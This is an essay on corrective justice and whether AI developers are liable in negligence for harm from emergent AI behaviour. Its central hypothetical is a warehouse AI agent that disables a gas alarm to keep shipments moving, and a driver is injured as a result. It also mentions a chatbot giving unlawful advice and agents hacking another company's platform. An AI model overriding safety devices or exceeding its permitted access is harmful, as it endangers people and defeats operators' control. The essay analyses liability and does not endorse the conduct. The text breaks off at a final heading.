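# Corrective justice and developers' liability for harm done by AI systems with no wrongful will

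## The problem: an injury done by a system that cannot do wrong

Tort law lets someone who has suffered a private wrong, such as a careless injury, sue the wrongdoer for compensation. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what justifies it. On one view, corrective justice, whoever wrongs another person owes that person repair, and courts in tort cases enforce that obligation. On a rival view, the deterrence account, courts are right to make injurers pay because the prospect of paying prevents future harm. The disagreement can seem academic when somebody's carelessness plainly caused the injury, but it becomes practical when an AI system injures someone through behaviour that nobody intended or programmed. The system cannot owe a duty or break one, so the question is whether the developer, the company that trained and released it, can still be the one who did wrong.

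Suppose a food distributor uses an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software, to run its warehouse's cold store. The cooling plant contains ammonia, a toxic gas, and a gas alarm stops all work and locks the loading doors whenever its sensor trips. The sensor trips often, usually for no good reason. The agent, whose task is to keep goods moving, switches the alarm off. Some days later a pipe leaks, no alarm sounds, and a visiting driver walks into the gas. The driver survives with damaged lungs and $2 million in medical bills and lost earnings. Nobody at the warehouse told the agent to touch the alarm, and none of the developer's instructions mention it. The distributor (called the deployer in this field) had set the agent up exactly as the developer advised.

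The accident has two versions. In the careless case, the developer skipped a standard pre-release test in which engineers put an agent in a simulated workplace and watch how it responds when a safety device keeps interrupting its task. If the developer had run it, they would have seen the agent disable the device. In the careful case, the developer ran that test and every other test then known, and the agent left the safety devices alone in all of them. The gas, the injury and the $2 million are the same in both cases.

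### What the driver would have to prove

A driver who sued the developer would probably plead negligence, harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Stricter rules govern defective products, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

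The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things that a plaintiff in negligence must ordinarily prove: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, usually of reasonable care; the defendant breached it; the plaintiff suffered a kind of damage that the law recognises; and the breach caused that damage. Causation requires both that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them was direct enough for a court to hold the defendant liable. The second requirement, proximate cause, normally limits liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. The plaintiff must show that each element is more probable than not.

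The driver can easily show the damage and its connection to the silent alarm, because a working alarm would have locked the doors. But this only connects the injury to what the agent did, and the driver needs to connect it to something the developer did badly. The skipped test is an obvious candidate in the careless case, but it is hard to name one in the careful case.

Intention is not one of the elements. A motorist who hits someone while looking at a phone is liable despite meaning no harm. Sincere effort is no defence either, as an old English case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* shows. A farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable because he had not taken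 the care a reasonable person would have taken. The driver therefore does not need to show what the developer's engineers were thinking. A court would compare what they did with what reasonable engineers would have done.

### How a model learns, and why it can surprise its makers

In conventional software, a programmer writes each instruction, so when the program misbehaves, somebody can in principle find the faulty line. A modern AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs using a vast number of weights, which are numbers learned in training rather than written by a programmer. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, largely from the internet, so that it learns to predict the next word. At each step, the training procedure compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce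 the difference. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions, and the procedure makes those that score well more likely.

Suppose the warehouse agent's score rose with the quantity of goods shipped on time. Training would then have made it more likely to take steps that get goods out on time, such as disabling an alarm that stops work. Writers on the subject call this emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that arises from training without anyone having programmed or intended it, and that the developer may not have predicted.

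The developer also cannot read the weights to find out what the agent will do. Ramakrishnan describes a modern model as largely opaque to human understanding. Developers learn about its behaviour mostly by giving it inputs and watching the outputs, and these tests cover only the situations that testers have thought to set up, which may not include a warehouse with a jumpy ammonia sensor. A careful developer can therefore run every known test, see nothing wrong, and release a system that will one day switch off an alarm.

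Real systems have behaved in ways their makers did not expect. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, recounts how New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2024 to advise small businesses, told owners that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had programmed it to give those answers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents surprised their creators by hacking into another company's platform. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that this kind of unpredictability weakens the direct connection between what a human intends and what a system does, on which existing tort principles were built.

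### The argument for a liability gap

Not every injury involving AI raises the difficulty. The British Columbia Law Institute, in BCLI's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, points out that the usual rules work well enough when a person uses AI deliberately to hurt someone, for instance by faking photographs of them. There the AI is a tool. The trouble starts when the system acts without human direction, because fault, intention and foreseeability are ideas about human reasoning. Applied to the driver's injury, the worry becomes an argument:

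1. One person owes another repair only for a wrong that the first did to the second.
2. The harmful act, switching off the alarm, was the system's act.
3. The system has no will and owes nobody a duty, so it cannot do wrong.
4. The developer neither intended nor foresaw the act.
5. So nobody wronged the driver, and the loss stays with the driver.

The first four lines are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. None of the premises is about testing. If the argument is sound, it clears a developer who skipped the test as well as one who ran every test, since neither foresaw what the agent would do. The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption that a developer can wrong the driver only through an act it intended or foresaw. Without that assumption, the developer could still be at fault even if the fourth premise is true.

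The phrase "responsibility gap" dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* argued that the customary ways of assigning responsibility no longer work for learning machines. On his account, people are responsible for what happens only if they have control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, control passes from maker to user along with the operating instructions, even unwritten ones. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because exploding is not something people understand candles to do. Occasionally nobody has enough control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive,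 and loses it in a hole. In such cases, society blames no one and absorbs the loss.

Matthias argues that learning machines greatly increase the number of events that nobody controls. One of his examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, and that nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay. Another example, closer to the warehouse case, is a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a small child. As techniques move from written code to neural networks and beyond, the programmer gradually becomes a "creator of software organisms". Matthias concluded that society could not realistically give up such machines, and that it would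 be unjust to hold people responsible for machine actions they could not sufficiently control.

The elevator and the robot pet keep learning after they leave the factory. The warehouse agent's weights may stay as the developer left them, but it will still meet situations that no tester tried, and the developer may be no better at predicting what it will do in them than at predicting what the elevator or the pet will do.

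Matthias set aside several questions that lawyers have since had to address. His paper mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although the case of the farmer with the hayrick shows that a court can hold someone liable who honestly did his best. In a note, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without properly warning of their dangers, but he calls that "a different point". In another note, he dismisses statistical foresight because knowing that 97 percent of elevators run close to their best performance does not rule out an error and so, in his view, does not help decide who is responsible. A developer may likewise know that a small share of its agents will do something dangerous, but not which agents or what they will do. Whether that knowledge is enough to make release a wrong is one of the main points in dispute.

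*Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Pinchas Huberman, 2020) sets out the legal version of the argument, in which tort law is understood as a practice of corrective justice. On this understanding, a court that orders a defendant to pay treats the two parties as the doer and the sufferer of the same wrong, which is why this defendant pays and this plaintiff receives the money. Where a machine's own learning produced the harmful behaviour, the harm may not trace back to wrongful conduct by any designer, manufacturer or user. In that case there is no wrongdoer to pay the plaintiff, and faultless victims bear the cost of the accidents. Huberman takes this argument seriously but does not treat it as conclusive.

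It arises from two separate obstacles. Deploying the machine may create no foreseeable and unreasonable risk, in which case nobody has acted wrongly. If somebody has acted wrongly, the plaintiff may still be unable to show that the wrongful act caused the harm, because something in the machine's surroundings might have shaped its behaviour instead. The driver in the careful case faces the first obstacle. The second could cause difficulty even in the careless case, if the developer's lawyers argued that the faulty sensor explains the agent's behaviour better than the missing test does.

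In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) argues that because autonomous machines are not legal persons and bear no duties, harm from their emergent behaviour looks to a court much like harm from a natural event, for which there is no one to sue. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, does not obviously solve the problem. The common law applies it to activities such as keeping wild animals or using explosives, and using a machine that may be safer than the person it replaces fits poorly in that category. But Huberman finds the comparison with nature morally wrong, because people put these machines to work for their own purposes.

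If a human night manager had carelessly switched off the alarm, the driver could have sued the manager, and the manager's employer would also have been liable, because employers are liable for torts their employees commit in the course of their work. Under the gap argument, the driver's $2 million depends on whether a person or a program switched off the alarm, an awkward result even for someone with no theory of tort.

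### Where the argument can fail

One answer is that the developer did the wrong, either through its own conduct or because the system's conduct counts as the developer's. A rival answer is that liability in at least some of these cases needs a different justification, such as preventing future harm.

The right answer depends on the premises, and each has to be tested differently. Premise 1 makes repair depend on a wrong, so its force depends on what corrective justice counts as a wrong and whether a wrong requires a bad will. Premise 2 assigns the act to the system, which helps the developer only if the system's behaviour breaks the link between the developer's conduct and the injury. Courts have long faced this question in cases where one person's carelessness gives another the chance to do damage. Testing premise 4, that the developer neither intended nor foresaw the act, requires a close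 look at what the developer did while training, testing and releasing the agent.

Opponents of premise 3, the claim that a system cannot do wrong, would judge the agent's behaviour as if a person had done it and hold whoever put the agent to work responsible for the result, as the law already does with employers. The case of the careful developer also challenges premise 1 in a new way. Strict liability makes people pay for harm they took reasonable care to avoid, so defenders of corrective justice have to say whether such a payment can still be repair for a wrong. Those who justify liability by deterrence drop premise 1 altogether. The conclusion, which leaves a loss with a single driver, assumes that the injury is small enough for one lawsuit and that the developer can pay for it. The question of what counts as a wrong has to come first, because every other premise depends on that idea.

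## What corrective justice asks of a wrongdoer

The argument for a liability gap depends on the assumption that a developer can wrong the driver only through an act it intended or foresaw. The clearest wrongs seem to support this assumption, since a thief chooses to take the wallet and a swindler knows that the story is false. By comparison, a developer that meant no harm and expected none can seem merely unlucky. Writers on corrective justice have had to decide whether every wrong requires intention or foresight, or whether these are only features that the worst wrongs share. The main accounts come from Aristotle and four modern authors.

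### Aristotle's judge

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates distributive justice, which concerns sharing things out, from corrective justice, which concerns putting things right. Partners who divide their profits fairly give more to the one who put in more. A judge settling a dispute between two people ignores merit, so it makes no difference whether a good man cheated a bad one or the other way round. The judge treats the two as equals and looks only at the injury that one did and the other suffered.

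Aristotle describes the remedy as arithmetic. If two people own $5 million each and one steals $2 million from the other, they end up with $7 million and $3 million, a difference of $4 million, or twice the amount stolen. The judge finds the midpoint, $5 million, and returns the thief's $2 million excess to the victim. Aristotle compares this to cutting a piece off the longer part of an unequally divided line and adding it to the shorter part.

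The arithmetic fits the warehouse injury badly because the driver lost $2 million and nobody gained it. If the developer and the driver had started with $5 million each, they would now hold $5 million and $3 million, and an award of $2 million would leave them with $3 million and $5 million, as unequal as before. Aristotle remarked that "gain" is not always the right word for someone who inflicts a wound, but he did not explain what the judge equalises when the injurer has gained nothing. Zipursky (2003), in *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice*, credits the legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib with a modern solution, understanding gains and losses as departures from what the parties owe each other rather than as changes in their wealth.

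State of mind plays no part in the arithmetic, but it matters a few chapters later, where Aristotle sorts injuries by how they came about. An injury contrary to reasonable expectation is a misadventure. An injury that could reasonably have been expected, but involved no vice, is a mistake, and it originates in the person who made it. Someone who injures another knowingly but in a fit of anger commits an act of injustice without being an unjust person. Only someone who injures by deliberate choice is unjust. In these terms, the careful case looks like a misadventure and the careless case like a mistake.

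Aristotle holds that people act unjustly only when they act voluntarily, knowing whom they affect, by what means and to what end. The developer in the careless case did not know what its agent would do, so on a strict reading it committed no act of injustice, and a defender of the gap argument can claim Aristotle's support. Yet Aristotle also allows that something can be unjust without being an act of injustice, and the judge he describes considers the injury, not the character of whoever caused it. It is unclear from the text whether that judge would make a careless person pay.

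Aristotle says that lifeless things, a hand, or a servant obeying an order can in a sense be said to kill, but that only the person in whom an action originates can act unjustly. The warehouse agent disabled the alarm only in this loose sense, so any injustice must lie with a person behind it.

### A right on one side, a duty on the other

Weinrib, a law professor at the University of Toronto, keeps Aristotle's judge and explains the equality that the arithmetic leaves obscure. *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice* (Weinrib, 2001) starts from an ordinary feature of lawsuits. A court that finds for the plaintiff makes a single judgment about both parties, rather than one decision to take money from the defendant and another to give money to the plaintiff. A good reason for that judgment therefore has to apply to both. The developer's wealth and the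 driver's need don't qualify, because each concerns only one party. Plenty of other people are also needier than the driver.

Weinrib rejects deterrence on the same ground. In an earlier lecture, *The Special Morality of Tort Law* (1989), he points out that courts that cared only about deterring carelessness would not need an injured plaintiff. They could fine careless developers that had not yet hurt anyone, and they would have no reason to give the money to the driver. A defender of deterrence might reply that paying victims is useful because it gives them a reason to sue, but that does not mean the developer owes this driver the money.

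A right and its matching duty apply to both parties at once. Others have a duty not to injure the driver because the driver has a right to an uninjured body, so a breach of that duty wrongs the driver in particular. Weinrib's leading example of a right and duty that don't match is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked loose his parcel, which contained fireworks. The explosion toppled some scales further along the platform, and the scales struck Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim because, even if the guards had wronged the man with the parcel, they had not wronged her. The driver has a stronger claim than Palsgraf because gas alarms exist to protect whoever walks in.

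Only beings with the capacity to act for purposes can stand in this relation. Weinrib calls this capacity by an old term, personality, and argues that private law presupposes it in both parties. Courts will not hold a defendant liable in tort without an act, meaning an outward expression of the will. In Aristotle's example, if someone seizes your hand and strikes a third person with it, you have not struck that person. But courts do not require the act to have any particular purpose, so on Weinrib's account a wrong needs a will, though the will can be decent. A motorist who runs someone over while hurrying to church is as liable as one hurrying to a robbery.

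For Weinrib, personality is a normative status and not a psychological trait, so the warehouse agent does not have it merely because it seemed to act for a purpose when it switched off the alarm to keep goods moving. A person holds rights that others must respect and owes them duties in return, and nobody at the warehouse owes the agent anything. A legislature could confer the status on the agent, as legislatures have done for companies, but a company has its own money and directors who decide what it does. The agent owns nothing, so a judgment against it would not compensate the driver.

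Weinrib also stresses that tort law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. This rule would not help the developer if its lawyers argued that it merely failed to run a test, because it also released the agent. Testing is part of releasing an agent carefully, just as braking is part of driving carefully, and a motorist who forgets to brake cannot plead a mere omission.

Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher and law professor also at Toronto, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Weinrib counts him among the theorists who accept the match between right and duty but reject the idea of personality. Ripstein's *Private Wrongs* (2016) bases tort law on the idea that each person is in charge of their own body and property, and that nobody else may use or damage them without permission. Unauthorized use is a wrong even if it does no harm and the user meant well. Someone who walks across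 someone else's field, honestly believing it is their own, still trespasses.

Damage is different, because people cannot go about their business without exposing each other to some risk. If every accidental injury were a wrong, nobody would be free to drive, build or keep a warehouse. For Ripstein, accidental damage therefore wrongs the victim when it comes from carelessness. After the gas has damaged the driver's lungs, the driver's entitlement to healthy lungs continues as a claim against whoever wrongfully caused the damage. Money is the nearest available substitute for what the driver lost.

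### Why an honest best is not enough

If careless people can commit wrongs, it matters how courts decide who was careless. The classic English case on this question is *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), which concerned the farmer with the hayrick. When a neighbour advised Menlove, the farmer, to take the rick down, he replied that he would "chance it". He tried to reduce the danger by cutting a kind of chimney through the hay, but the rick caught fire and burned Vaughan's cottages.

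Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, since he was not to blame for lacking the highest order of intelligence. The judges refused. Chief Justice Tindal observed that under that test liability would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and the court kept to the caution that a person of ordinary prudence would use, which lawyers call the objective standard of care. Menlove's remark that he would chance it suggests that he took the risk knowingly, but the rule also covers people who lack the intelligence to recognize a risk. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal applied it to a learner driver on her third lesson, holding her to the standard of a competent, experienced motorist.

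Under this standard a developer cannot defend itself by showing that its engineers were new to the work and tried hard. That may seem harsh, but the reasons for it concern the person exposed to the risk. For Weinrib, a standard that varied with Menlove's abilities would let Menlove's personal qualities set the terms on which his neighbour had to live, and the two would no longer be equals. The legal theorist Richard Wright makes a related point in a passage reproduced in *Breach of Duty in Negligence*. If care depended on each person's capacities, he argues, the risks you had to put up with would depend on whom you happened to meet. This matters for AI systems too, since a visitor to a warehouse does not know who trained the agent that runs it.

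Some writers would still let a good excuse defeat the claim. George Fletcher proposed that courts should not hold people liable for acting in understandable ignorance or under pressure if anyone in the same position would have done the same. Weinrib objects that an excuse is a reason to go easy on the person who did the injury, but not a reason to deny the injured person the right to repair. A court that excused the developer out of compassion would leave the driver to bear the loss.

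In *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), which Weinrib cites as a case of liability without moral blame, a man who had a stroke at the wheel was liable for the crash that followed, although he did not realise how impaired he was. In 1997 the Court of Appeal was more lenient towards a lorry driver whose blood sugar had dropped without his knowing it. It asked how a reasonably competent driver unaware of the condition would have behaved, and it found no negligence. The objective standard therefore holds developers to what a reasonable developer would have known and done, and does not make them liable for whatever goes wrong. The developer in the careful case can rely on that standard as much as the driver in the careless case can.

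*The Innocence of Negligence* raises a more radical objection, that people are not morally to blame for failing to notice a risk. If so, liability for unwitting carelessness does not rest on fault, and courts that impose it are imposing a form of strict liability. Anyone who thinks tort law redresses culpable wrongs should then either demand proof of real culpability or explain why it is right to shift losses onto people who merely caused them.

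The objection applies to those who think a wrong must be blameworthy. Weinrib does not, because he thinks carelessness is a failure to treat the other person as an equal, and someone can fail in that way without deserving blame. But he still has to explain to Menlove why he should pay for a mental limitation he did not choose. The best answer is probably that somebody has to bear the loss, and Menlove's rick put the cottages at risk while Vaughan did nothing to endanger Menlove. A company has a weaker complaint than Menlove did, because it can hire people who know more than its present staff, or delay the release until it finds them.

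### Fault in the act and fault in the person

In *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), the legal philosopher Jules Coleman defuses much of this dispute by distinguishing fault in an action from fault in the person who does it. An act can fall short of the standard everyone has a right to expect even if the person has an excuse that removes all blame. Criminal courts consider blame because they punish people, but a tort court must decide who bears a loss, which remains even when the person who caused it has an excuse.

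Suppose the developer skipped the workplace test because its safety team believed that the release team had run it, and the release team believed that the safety team had. Everyone was conscientious and nobody decided to take a risk, so a search for a guilty engineer would probably fail. The company's act was still faulty, because it released an agent without a standard pre-release test. Coleman's distinction suits companies well because a court can judge what the company did without deciding whose character was at fault.

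Coleman's *The Practice of Corrective Justice* also explains why the duty of repair falls on one party instead of on everybody. When a hurricane destroys homes, the victims' neighbours and fellow citizens all have a reason to help, though none of them caused the damage. If you promise to meet someone for lunch, you have a reason to turn up that nobody else has. If you accidentally knock a stranger down in a crowded street, decency may require you to help them up, even if you did nothing wrong and even if a gust of wind threw you into them. But you have a duty to repair their losses only if you acted wrongfully in some way. Coleman defines corrective justice as the principle that people must repair the wrongful losses for which they are responsible.

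These comparisons help with Huberman's worry that a court will see harm from an AI system's emergent behaviour as something like a natural event. If the leak at the warehouse were like a hurricane, the driver would have a claim to everyone's help but no claim to repair against anyone in particular. Under Coleman's principle, the leak is a different kind of case if somebody's wrongful conduct is responsible for the loss. But much depends on what "responsible" means, and Coleman acknowledges that his principle is incomplete without an account of what counts as a loss, what makes a loss wrongful, and when a person is responsible for one.

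### Why the wrongdoer and not a fund

*Corrective Justice, Corrected*, by Gardner, recounts how Coleman came to tie repair to the wrongdoer. Coleman had earlier thought that corrective justice was done whenever wrongful gains and losses disappeared, by whatever means. Everyone who had gained wrongfully could pay into a common pool, and everyone who had lost wrongfully could draw on it. On that view, a fund to which every AI developer contributed could do the driver full justice, even if the developer of the warehouse agent never paid the driver directly. At a meeting in Oxford in 1990, the philosophers Stephen Perry and Joseph Raz raised objections, and Coleman came to accept that the duty to repair belongs to someone in particular.

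John Gardner, an Oxford professor of jurisprudence, agreed that Coleman was right to change his view but doubted his reasons. One was that the old view blurred the line between corrective and distributive justice. Gardner replied that the line is hard to draw on any view. If an attacker has arranged things so that either he or his victim must go blind, most people would say that the attacker should bear the loss, and that the victim may therefore fight back. If the attacker wins and the victim goes blind, the same principle seems to require the attacker to bear the costs of the blindness. Gardner asked why that should be a new kind of justice, when it looks like the same principle applied a little later.

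In *What Is Tort Law For?* (2011), Gardner explained the duty of repair by arguing that the reasons for a duty remain after someone breaks it. If you promise to visit a friend in hospital on Monday and fail, the friend's loneliness is still a reason to go on Tuesday. The developer had a duty to take care because the driver's health and livelihood matter. They still matter after the leak. The developer can no longer prevent the injury, so it has to do the next best thing and pay for treatment and lost earnings.

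This explanation doesn't refer to the developer's state of mind, and whether it requires fault depends on the original duty. Trying is enough to satisfy a duty to try, but someone with a duty to succeed breaks it by failing, however careful they were.

| Account | Who can commit a wrong | Is a bad state of mind needed? | Is fault needed? | Why this defendant pays this plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
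| Aristotle | A person in whom the act originates | Knowledge, for an act of injustice; the judge's arithmetic mentions none | Unclear for unwitting harm | One did the injury that the other suffered |
| Weinrib | Anyone who can act for purposes and owe duties | No | Yes, for accidents, by an objective standard | The defendant broke a duty founded on the plaintiff's right |
| Coleman | Anyone who can be responsible for a loss | No | Usually, but in the act and not the person | The defendant is responsible for the plaintiff's wrongful loss |
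| Ripstein | Anyone in charge of their own body and property | No | Yes for accidental damage, no for unauthorised use | The plaintiff's right survives the injury as a claim against the injurer |
| Gardner | Anyone who can act on reasons and owe duties | No | Depends on the duty | The reasons for the broken duty still apply to whoever broke it |

### A rival that keeps the wrong and drops the duty to repair

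The American law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky agree that torts are wrongs but deny that tort law makes wrongdoers repair them. Their view, civil recourse theory, is that tort law gives the victim of a wrong a power to act against the wrongdoer through the courts. If the victim never uses that power, the state does not step in and the victim receives nothing. Zipursky thinks this theory gives a better description of what courts do than corrective justice can.

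He begins with remedies. Besides compensating victims, courts order defendants to stop, award token sums to plaintiffs who have lost nothing, and sometimes add punitive damages well beyond the loss. One would not expect these remedies if the point of tort law were to make victims whole.

Zipursky also argues that courts often refuse to make defendants pay for injuries they carelessly and foreseeably caused. For example, someone who carelessly wrecks a bridge usually owes nothing to shopkeepers on the far side who lose trade. Weinrib's answer to such cases is that people can lose money without losing anything they had a right to, so nobody has wronged the shopkeepers. This answer works only to the extent that the limits of liability follow the limits of people's rights.

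Zipursky's deepest disagreement with corrective justice is about what the developer owes between the injury and the judgment. Coleman holds that the developer in the careless case owes the driver repair as soon as the injury happens, so the court enforces an existing debt. Zipursky finds no such legal duty. A developer that waits to see whether the driver will sue breaks no law, and if the driver wins, the judgment lets the driver collect but does not enforce any earlier duty to pay. Defenders of corrective justice can answer that a company that pays an injured person without waiting for a lawsuit is paying a debt, not making a gift. Zipursky could accept that the company has a moral duty to pay and still deny that tort law imposes one.

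Goldberg and Zipursky also object to the idea that damages are the next best way to perform a broken duty, which is close to Gardner's explanation. Money rarely does what the original duty would have done, and $2 million will not heal the driver's lungs. They prefer to say that the wrongdoer has become answerable to the victim for what it did. But Gardner's explanation requires only that paying for treatment serves the driver's health better than doing nothing.

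Civil recourse theory may not fit the law it claims to describe. Calnan (2012), in *The Distorted Reality of Civil Recourse Theory*, would like tort law to be a law of wrongs but thinks judges have made it into something more mixed. Since the late nineteenth century, scholars and judges who wanted tort law to serve social goals have reworked its concepts, and public policy has entered even negligence, supposedly the core of the law of wrongs. Goldberg and Zipursky concede that strict liability for unusually dangerous activities may be a true exception to their theory, but they place it at the margin of tort law. Calnan thinks they badly underestimate its importance and should present their theory as a proposal for reform.

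This criticism matters for the driver because a court deciding whether AI developers owe a duty to people they have never dealt with might well consider how a ruling would affect the industry. Civil recourse theorists can say that such reasoning is out of place, but if judges regularly reason this way, it is hard to say that tort law excludes it. Calnan's evidence is a problem for corrective justice as a description of what courts do, but less so as a moral claim about what developers owe, since courts may fail to enforce a duty that exists.

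The choice between corrective justice and civil recourse theory makes little difference to whether the developer wronged the driver. Goldberg and Zipursky accept the objective standard and regard anyone who falls short of it as a wrongdoer, even someone who could not have done better. If the careful developer did nothing wrong, civil recourse theory gives the driver no power to sue for negligence either.

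### Who can have wronged the driver

On all the modern accounts, only beings that can owe duties can do wrong. The warehouse agent cannot owe duties, so the third premise of the gap argument, that the system cannot do wrong, holds on all of them. But that does not protect the developer, which is a company and therefore a person in law. It can own property, make promises and break duties, and it acted when it trained and released the agent. The distributor is also a legal person, and if it was careless, it too could have wronged the driver.

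The assumption about intention and foresight has much less support. Only Aristotle gives it real backing, and he wrote about the injustice of acts without settling whether an unwitting injurer should pay. The modern writers require a being that can act and owe duties, and mostly also conduct that falls short of a standard. For accidental harm, none of them requires malice or a conscious decision to take a risk. They disagree about how far people should have to pay for harm they cause without any fault.

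Intentional torts are the exception. A plaintiff suing for battery must show that the defendant meant to make contact with the plaintiff's body, and a plaintiff suing for deceit must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Even these torts seldom require ill will. A surgeon who performs an operation that the patient has refused commits battery, even if the surgeon meant to help. The developer did not intend any contact with the driver, so a battery claim would fail in both versions of the accident unless a court could somehow find that intention in the agent and attribute it to the developer.

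The fourth premise, that the developer neither intended nor foresaw the act, is much weaker in a negligence claim, where lack of intention is irrelevant. Lack of foresight helps the developer only if a reasonable developer in its place would not have foreseen the danger either, which is hard to show if the developer skipped the test designed to reveal that danger.

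## The developer's own fault in training and releasing the system

The developer can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen an agent switching off a gas alarm. The strength of this defence depends on how precisely a defendant has to foresee an accident. Nobody could have predicted this particular alarm, leak and driver, so careless people would hardly ever be liable if courts required that much precision. But nearly every accident would count as foreseeable if a defendant only had to foresee that some AI agent would eventually hurt somebody.

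### The kind of harm and the way it happens

In a negligence claim, foreseeability determines whom a defendant must take care not to hurt. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people with whom it has no contract. A driver making a delivery is plainly one of them. Foreseeability also helps decide whether the defendant was careless, because nobody has to guard against dangers that a reasonable person would not have thought of. Finally, it limits which consequences a careless defendant has to pay for.

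The leading case on that limit is *The Wagon Mound*, named after a ship whose crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour in 1951. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, and about two days later it caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that those responsible for the ship could have foreseen that the oil would foul the slipways, but could not reasonably have known that it would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that they did not have to pay for the fire, even though their carelessness had caused it, because a reasonable person would not have foreseen damage of that kind.

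Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords considered an accident that was foreseeable in outline but not in detail. Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended under a canvas tent, with paraffin lamps around it, while they went for tea. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps. It fell into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts had rejected his claim because nobody could have expected an explosion. The Lords allowed it because anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned. Lord Reid wrote that "a known source of danger" had caused the accident, and that the unforeseeable way in which it did so was no defence.

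The driver's lawyers would rely on *Hughes*. If an agent that controls a building's systems interferes with a safety device, people nearby may suffer whatever injury the device was there to prevent. The developer's lawyers would describe the harm more narrowly and could cite *Doughty v Turner* (1964), in which an asbestos cement cover slid into a vat of molten liquid at a factory. It caused no harmful splash, but soon afterwards a chemical reaction unknown at the time made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. The English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, although either could have burned him.

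The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and judges have plenty of room to choose a description that suits the result they want. van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and note that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay. But the cases do differ, because everybody knew that paraffin lamps burn children, while nobody knew that the factory's cover could make the liquid erupt. The driver therefore needs to show that agents of this sort were a known source of danger, even if the way this one caused harm was new.

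### Knowing that a system is unpredictable

A developer's statement that "we knew it might do things we could not predict" could be an admission of fault as easily as an excuse. In 1955 Emil Decina, who knew he was prone to epileptic seizures, drove alone through Buffalo, New York, had a seizure, and killed four children with his car. He could not have predicted when the seizure would come or controlled the car once it did. New York's highest court nevertheless allowed prosecutors to charge him with criminal negligence because he had chosen to drive knowing the danger. The main difference between Decina and the English lorry driver, who won his case after his blood sugar dropped without his knowledge, is that Decina knew from his medical history that he was at risk.

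This reasoning could make liability too broad. Every drug company knows that a new medicine might have undiscovered side effects, and if such general awareness made people liable, nobody could safely sell anything new. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients had become paralysed after routine operations in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into glass ampoules of anaesthetic through invisible cracks. Doctors did not generally learn of that danger until 1951. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". The hospital was not careless merely because everyone in 1947 knew that medicine held unknown dangers. Likewise, a developer is not at fault merely because it admits that a model may surprise people. It must have known, or have been in a position to know, roughly what sort of misbehaviour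 to expect and that such misbehaviour was a real possibility.

That kind of knowledge can be statistical. Suppose that in the careful case the developer ran the agent through the simulated workplace 3,000 times and it never disabled the safety device. An agent that would disable the device once in 10,000 encounters still has about a 74 percent chance of getting through all 3,000 runs without doing so, while one that would disable it once in 1,000 encounters has about a 5 percent chance. The developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but it has no reason to think the rate is zero.

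Suppose the developer supplies the agent to 2,000 warehouses, each with an oversensitive alarm that trips once a week. The agent would encounter about 104,000 tripped alarms a year and, at a rate of one in 10,000, would disable about ten of them. If one in fifty of those disabled alarms led to an injury before anyone noticed, somebody would get hurt about once every five years. The developer can use these figures to estimate how much danger it is creating, and a court needs that estimate to judge whether creating the danger was reasonable. Matthias thought such figures irrelevant to responsibility because they do not identify the machine that will fail, but Decina did not know which journey would end in a seizure either.

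If real warehouses differ from the simulated one, 3,000 clean runs are much weaker evidence, and the developer has to rely on what researchers know about how trained systems misbehave.

### What the field knew by 2026

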